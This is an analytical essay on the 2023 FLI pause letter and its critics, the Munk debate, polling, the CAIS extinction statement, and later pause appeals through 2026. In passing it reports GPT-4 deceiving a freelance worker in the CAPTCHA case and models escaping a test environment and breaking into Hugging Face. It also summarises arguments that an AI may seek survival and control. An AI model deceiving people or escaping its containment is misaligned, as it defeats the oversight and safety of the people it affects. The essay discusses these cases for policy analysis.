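FLI cited twelve pieces of research in the letter, and four of the cited researchers objected within days. Three of them, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. Mitchell told Reuters that FLI took questionable ideas for granted and so promoted priorities that benefit its own supporters. She added that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted Bender's list of those harms: concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information supply and the natural environment. Bender also denied that anyone was developing a "digital mind", a phrase from the letter.

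Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, the fourth, had argued in her own paper that AI already in use could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She therefore accepted that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but disagreed that it had to reach human level first. Her objection weakens FLI's proposal more than Margaret Mitchell's or Bender's does, because the proposal expressly excluded products already on the market.

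The philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermism, the view that people today have a moral duty to secure humanity's long-term future. Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, drawn in billionaires and companies, and were now panicking at how quickly the results had come. Torres also complained that FLI had not mentioned social justice or the harm OpenAI had already done, such as the very low pay of Kenyan workers who reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT.

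Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that when FLI cited researchers, it claimed only that they endorsed the sentence citing them, not the letter. CAIS director Dan Hendrycks, whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events. In its FAQ, FLI named discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among the problems it wanted solved, and listed laws it had supported. Tegmark argued in Time that refusing to discuss superintelligence because it distracts from other problems is like refusing to discuss an approaching asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

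The asteroid comparison can persuade only someone who already believes that AI threatens extinction, and Bender did not. The two camps agreed more about present harms than their statements suggested. Winfield, who signed the letter, was angry about the treatment of Kenyan content moderators, much as Torres was. The camps disagreed about whether talk of extinction would draw attention away from such people, and neither offered evidence on that.

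Other critics thought a pause would feed the hype about AI. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQ that it might be wrong about AGI, but argued that existing systems were dangerous enough. It cited the CAPTCHA case, writing that GPT-4 "could be prompted into" tricking the freelance worker. Its policy paper two weeks later left out the prompting. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, had looked into the case and objected to such retellings. In an interview with The Hub (2023), she said that GPT-4 had no access to the web and that a person typed everything in and had also suggested using a freelancer. Her account is compatible with the FAQ but not really with the policy paper.

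The loudest objection Tegmark heard was that China would catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that, and Tegmark called the competition a "suicide race" that only the AI would win. FLI's answer works only for a short pause, since a longer one would give rivals more time. Tegmark's answer applies to a pause of any length, but only if whoever builds superintelligence will probably lose control of it.

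Bill Gates argued that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. FLI partly agreed, since it had called on all key actors to pause. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But the biologists had already halted the work themselves, and they had far less money at stake than the AI companies of 2023. Some people also suspected Elon Musk of trying to slow down OpenAI. Tegmark found the idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

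### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio argued for the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto, a public debate in which the audience votes before and after. Melanie Mitchell argued against it, as did Yann LeCun, whose name someone had forged on the pause letter. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, had interviewed all four beforehand for The Hub.

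LeCun regarded safe AI as an engineering problem, like safe turbojets, which nobody could have designed in 1930. He expected engineers to build smarter systems gradually, test them in isolation and switch off any that misbehaved. He thought machines would have no urge to dominate, because humans got that urge from evolving as a social species. He also thought that if criminals used AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI. He called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" but expected developers to drop them within five years. More than three years later, developers still build their leading systems on them.

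Bengio argued that an AI could seek control without an urge to dominate, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better if it survives and controls its surroundings. He said people also find it very hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. Once many people had access to smarter-than-human AI, he was almost certain that somebody would misuse it. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous in itself, and he did not know whether smarter-than-human AI was three or thirty years away, but he wanted to start preparing in either case.

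Tegmark also warned that competition could leave people neither needed nor in control, even without a rogue machine or a malicious user. He argued that companies that keep human workers and managers will lose to companies that replace them with AI, and that armies and governments face the same pressure. This is the best reply to LeCun, who told Griffiths that if safe AI proved impossible, "we're just not going to build it". LeCun's example was the nuclear-powered car, which engineers gave up as too dangerous. Companies lost little to their competitors by giving up nuclear cars, but Tegmark's argument implies that they would lose much more by giving up AI.

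Melanie Mitchell rejected the premise, arguing that present systems had no desires and were only tools. She thought that only bad actors could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and that society's many layers of protection would stop them.

| Vote | For the motion | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| First result shown afterwards | 61% | 39% |
| Final tally | 64% | 36% |

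These figures come from Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) and a reader's update below it. The team that gains votes wins, so *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (Munk Debates, 2023) lists LeCun and Melanie Mitchell as the winners, with a 3% swing, although nearly two thirds of voters still sided with Tegmark and Bengio.

The swing is too small to mean much. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. Even 1,000 replies from a random sample of the audience would leave a margin of error of about three points, as large as the swing. Von Wendt, who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, counted an almost even split in a show of hands among the people seated behind the stage, so the real shift may have been larger.

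Before the debate, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced afterwards that only 3% had done so. That figure was the net change, so many more could have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

### The opinion polls

FLI was encouraged by two national polls that spring, by YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos. At the end of May, Jones (2023) cited them in *Progress on the EU AI Act!* as signs that people were finally "looking up". He reported that a majority of Americans in both polls were concerned about the risk that powerful AI poses to human societies, and that 61% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll considered AI an existential risk.

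Someone can expect AI to cause mass unemployment or a flood of fake news without expecting it to cause human extinction. Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees mostly had these societal worries, and many of them might have agreed with a question about risks to society but disagreed with one about extinction. The 61% therefore depends heavily on the question's wording, and "existential risk" is how Jones summarised the answer for FLI's subscribers.

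The polls suggest that by late May 2023 a politician who took up the risks of AI would have had much of the American public on their side, but neither result can show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. That would require asking the same question before and after the letter, and even then a rise could have other causes. GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in May. A pollster could have isolated the letter's effect by telling a random half of the respondents about it before asking the question.

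## From the pause letter to the Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter.

### Where the sentence came from

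Fung (2023) reported in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* that David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, first proposed the statement. CAIS also credits him with the idea of writing one sentence instead of a longer letter, to draw a broader consensus. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement in 2023. None of these accounts gives a month, so it is unclear whether he proposed it before FLI published its letter or in reaction to it.

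Krueger's reasons were much older. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls joining the University of Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning and finding that his colleagues had hardly thought about extinction. Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors, attributed such worries to people reading "too much science fiction". In the mid-2010s Bengio sent the group an article criticising FLI's first big open letter on AI, and Krueger defended the alarmists in an email thread of 66 replies. But he thought the research agenda that came with the letter lacked urgency, "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". The 2023 statement also aimed for wide support, but it kept the most alarming claim and dropped almost everything else.

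Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. He said CAIS had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also told Fortune that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The pause letter had run into this problem, as even some of its signatories disagreed with much of the text.

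In its introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks few others share her fear. A list of respected signatories removes that reason, even without a policy proposal. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

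CAIS first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. It then spread to several major laboratories, where some employees signed it. CAIS released it to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

### The two texts and their signature checks

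| | Pause letter | CAIS statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main request | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority |
| Role for governments | Impose a moratorium if laboratories do not pause quickly; adopt further rules | None specified |
| Who could sign | Anyone, through a public form | Experts and public figures who met CAIS's bar |
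| Early count | Over 1,100 | More than 350 |
| Leading laboratories | Few signatures | Chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Checks | FLI contacted the best-known signatories, but at first displayed other names unchecked | CAIS confirmed names by email or personal contact |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on the day of the release that signatures had been verified through email confirmation and personal contact. Someone helping the organisers explained on a forum that signatories had to confirm through their work email address. This is a stronger check than confirming any mailbox, since a forger cannot easily get an address at somebody else's university. Some submissions still came from addresses that CAIS could not tie to the person named, so the team assessed those separately.

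CAIS also published only names above "a certain bar", because it thought a more selective list would carry more authority. The helper did not define the bar. The public list has two groups, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second includes both a former president of Estonia and the musician Grimes.

These checks were slow. A commenter under *Statement on AI Extinction*, CAIS's announcement on the Alignment Forum, complained that no new names had appeared since at least a day before the launch. People he had asked to sign could not find their names on the list, and one person told him the organisation "seems untrustworthy". He was especially frustrated because this was the second such effort to mishandle its signatures. The helper replied that the team was working around the clock, that some people had overlooked the confirmation email, and that CAIS had now warned signatories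 to expect a delay.

CAIS's mistake was less serious because a delay annoys a real signatory for a few days, whereas the early forgeries on FLI's letter attributed views to people who had never signed it. Sam Altman and Bill Gates, two of the people whose names were forged on the pause letter, are on CAIS's list.

### Why some people signed only the second

Altman had criticised the pause letter at an MIT event on 13 April. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he called it "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that OpenAI would not do so "for some time". He also complained that FLI had left out safety issues with what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

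Altman signed CAIS's sentence but not the pause letter. Meyer suggested that the leaders of the laboratories liked the sentence because it did not limit their future options, which is the more convincing explanation. A lack of nuance cannot explain Altman's choice because, as Meyer pointed out, the sentence has no technical content. By late May Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation, supported licences for makers of the most advanced models, and proposed an international body like the nuclear inspectorate, so he could sign without changing his position. If OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 soon, a six-month pause might have had little effect on its work. But FLI also wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused.

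Hinton's job explains only part of his choice. He confirmed on 1 May that he had left Google the week before so he could speak freely about the risks, according to CNN's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*. He still rejected a pause once he was free to support one. Fortune (2023) reported that he called it "utterly unrealistic" and expected China to carry on if the United States stopped. MIT Sloan reported a similar argument about companies, that stopping might be rational but nobody could prevent Google and Microsoft from competing. Hinton also thought the risk was existential and close enough to need a lot of resources immediately. The CAIS statement let him express that view without endorsing a policy he thought would fail, and he would probably have declined FLI's letter even if he had left Google earlier.

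Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said that nobody could have monitored a pause. He also said a long one might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and far more people would have the computing power to build dangerous systems when it ended. He hesitated over the CAIS statement too, because he wanted to add a sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk.

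The sentence also attracted people who thought a six-month pause was too weak. In *Statement on AI Risk*, Worley (2023) noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for many years, signed it after declining to sign FLI's letter. Yudkowsky wanted governments to ban developing the most advanced systems. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the letter but accepted that AI could threaten humanity's survival, also signed.

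Several leading people signed both:

- Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted about its letter;
- Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, all of FLI;
- Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI;
- the AI researchers Andrew Barto, Vincent Conitzer and Phillip Isola, and the AI ethics specialist Nell Watson.

Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, whom headlines had associated with the pause letter, did not sign the Statement on AI Risk. Neither did Meta's leaders, as CAIS pointed out in its press release, although a research scientist and a marketing-science director at Meta did.

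### The charge of publicity and regulatory capture

Critics doubted the executives' motives for signing. "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Baker thought talk of hypothetical extinction distracted regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and other present harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" before a fight they don't intend to have, though he conceded that most of them meant well.

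Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected to the executives' calls for regulation, since social media companies had once asked for rules to get a say in them. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding. A reader commenting on a copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted a related argument from the Telegraph that large companies can afford heavy regulation that would put a new competitor out of business.

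Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He thought it reckless to prioritise only present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. This answers the complaint about distraction but not the one about self-interest. A week later, the Center for AI Safety used its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* to back proposals from the AI ethics community, including legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm. This is a better answer to the complaint about self-interest, because the laboratories would have had to pay under such a rule.

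Defenders on the forum also pointed out that most of the signatories were academics with no product to sell. That weakens the charge against the statement as a whole, but not against the executives. Altman had asked for regulation, but had also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules, before partly backing down. He may well have wanted regulation on his own terms, and he could still have sincerely feared extinction.

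The security expert Bruce Schneier, one of the better-known signatories, had second thoughts about signing. Two days after the release, Schneier (2023) wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, but that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

### Whether the letter led to the statement

Journalists immediately linked the statement to the March letter. Goudarzi (2023) called the statement "yet another warning" and described the letter in the next paragraph. The Los Angeles Times wrote that experts had come together "again". This coverage shows that the statement came second and dealt with a similar subject, but not that the letter led to it.

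The overlap in signatories is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn had long worked on extinction risk through FLI and would presumably have signed CAIS's sentence without the March letter. The statement was news because of the signatories who had not signed the letter, including Altman, Hassabis and Hinton, who had all rejected the letter's main proposal.

If the letter helped cause the statement, it most plausibly did so by making it easier for people to speak. Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that people had kept quiet for fear of looking like "scare-mongering luddites", and that the letter "made it socially acceptable" to talk about slowing down. Krueger and Hendrycks independently described the same fear. According to O'Brien (2023), in *Experts*, Krueger remembered researchers who worried about their careers, and Hendrycks said that many people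 had been "silently speaking among each other". If the letter eased that fear in April, CAIS would have found it easier to collect signatures in May.

But other events had a similar effect. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had surprised many researchers, and Hinton's departure from Google made extinction a respectable subject, which a letter associated with Musk could not do. Hinton was also among the first to see the CAIS statement, so his example may have mattered more to later signatories than anything FLI did.

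The letter may have influenced the form of the statement too. CAIS left out the demand for a pause, which had kept the laboratories' leaders from signing the letter, and Hendrycks's remark about a menu of interventions fits FLI's letter, which called for a pause and seven further measures. He didn't name the letter, though, and anyone trying to build a broad coalition might also have decided against listing interventions.

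FLI wrote on the day that it "did not develop this statement", but the pause letter may still have influenced the people who did. Krueger had the motive long before 2023, and CAIS was a separate organisation that could collect names itself, so a similar statement would probably have appeared without the letter. The letter more likely helped with the statement's reception and perhaps with some of the signatures. A dated record of Krueger's proposal could show whether he made it before late March, in which case the letter cannot have given him the idea.

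### FLI's response and the missing pause

FLI strongly supported the statement and used it to argue for specific policies. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) took CAIS's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics literally and borrowed from the rules for nuclear technology, biology and medicine. FLI recommended:

- international agreements to limit high-risk AI, modelled on the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons and including official talks between the leading AI nations;
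- intergovernmental organisations like the International Atomic Energy Agency, to promote peaceful uses and make sure that countries enforce safeguards;
- audits of a developer's safety and security procedures before large training runs, a licence before deployment, and monitoring afterwards;
- a ban on open-source publication of the most powerful systems, unless they meet particularly rigorous safety and ethics requirements;
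- a pause in developing systems that "significantly exceed the current state-of-the-art".

FLI modelled the licence on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A developer would have to show that its system posed no undue risk and that the expected benefits outweighed the harms. In April FLI had asked auditors to certify that any remaining risks were tolerable, but had not proposed a test of benefits. The limits on open release also went further than its April proposal for tracing leaks.

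FLI now put the pause last and no longer specified six months. The new wording was also looser, because a developer could have trained a system slightly more powerful than GPT-4 without "significantly" exceeding it.

FLI admitted that two months of hearings, White House meetings and public concern had produced "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". If anything, it wrote, the laboratories had sped up. Altman had said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but the company was following its own schedule and had not promised to wait. By September, Aguirre was complaining in FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) that AI companies were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur".

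Tegmark nevertheless considered the letter a success. He told The Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but that competition had trapped them in a "race to the bottom". He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and that his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing one.

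This is a much easier goal to meet than the pause the letter demanded. It is believable, though, since few of the early signatories interviewed that spring had expected a pause either. Tegmark's proposal had also changed by September. He now wanted governments to agree on safety standards for more powerful models, and expected the pause to follow because companies would need time to meet them.

### The appeals of 2025 and 2026

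FLI's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, combined the two forms. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). The statement is almost as short as CAIS's but, like the pause letter, makes a demand. It replaces the letter's fixed six months with conditions for lifting the ban.

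Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reproduces the preamble, which introduces a "succinct statement" intended to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who share its concerns. CAIS had used the same words in 2023. The shared wording is evidence that CAIS influenced FLI, and it is stronger than any evidence that the pause letter influenced the CAIS statement.

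Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the companies about a pause and used their own words to accuse them of betraying their commitments. These included Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause scaling whenever it outran the company's ability to follow safety procedures.

The laboratories have also moved closer to FLI's position. On 4 June 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, employees of several laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early copy of the statement has 1,171 names, and the total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

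The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are*, that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". They wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it.

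This request falls between the pause letter and the CAIS statement. It is more specific than the CAIS statement, but it leaves open whether anyone should ever use the tools. It also accepts Tegmark's earlier argument about competition. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and John Schulman signed both this letter and the CAIS statement. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed this letter, whereas Meta's leaders had not signed the 2023 statement.

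Some signatories went further than the shared text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Krueger went further still in his testimony to the Canadian committee, where he asked for immediate international action to slow or pause AI development.
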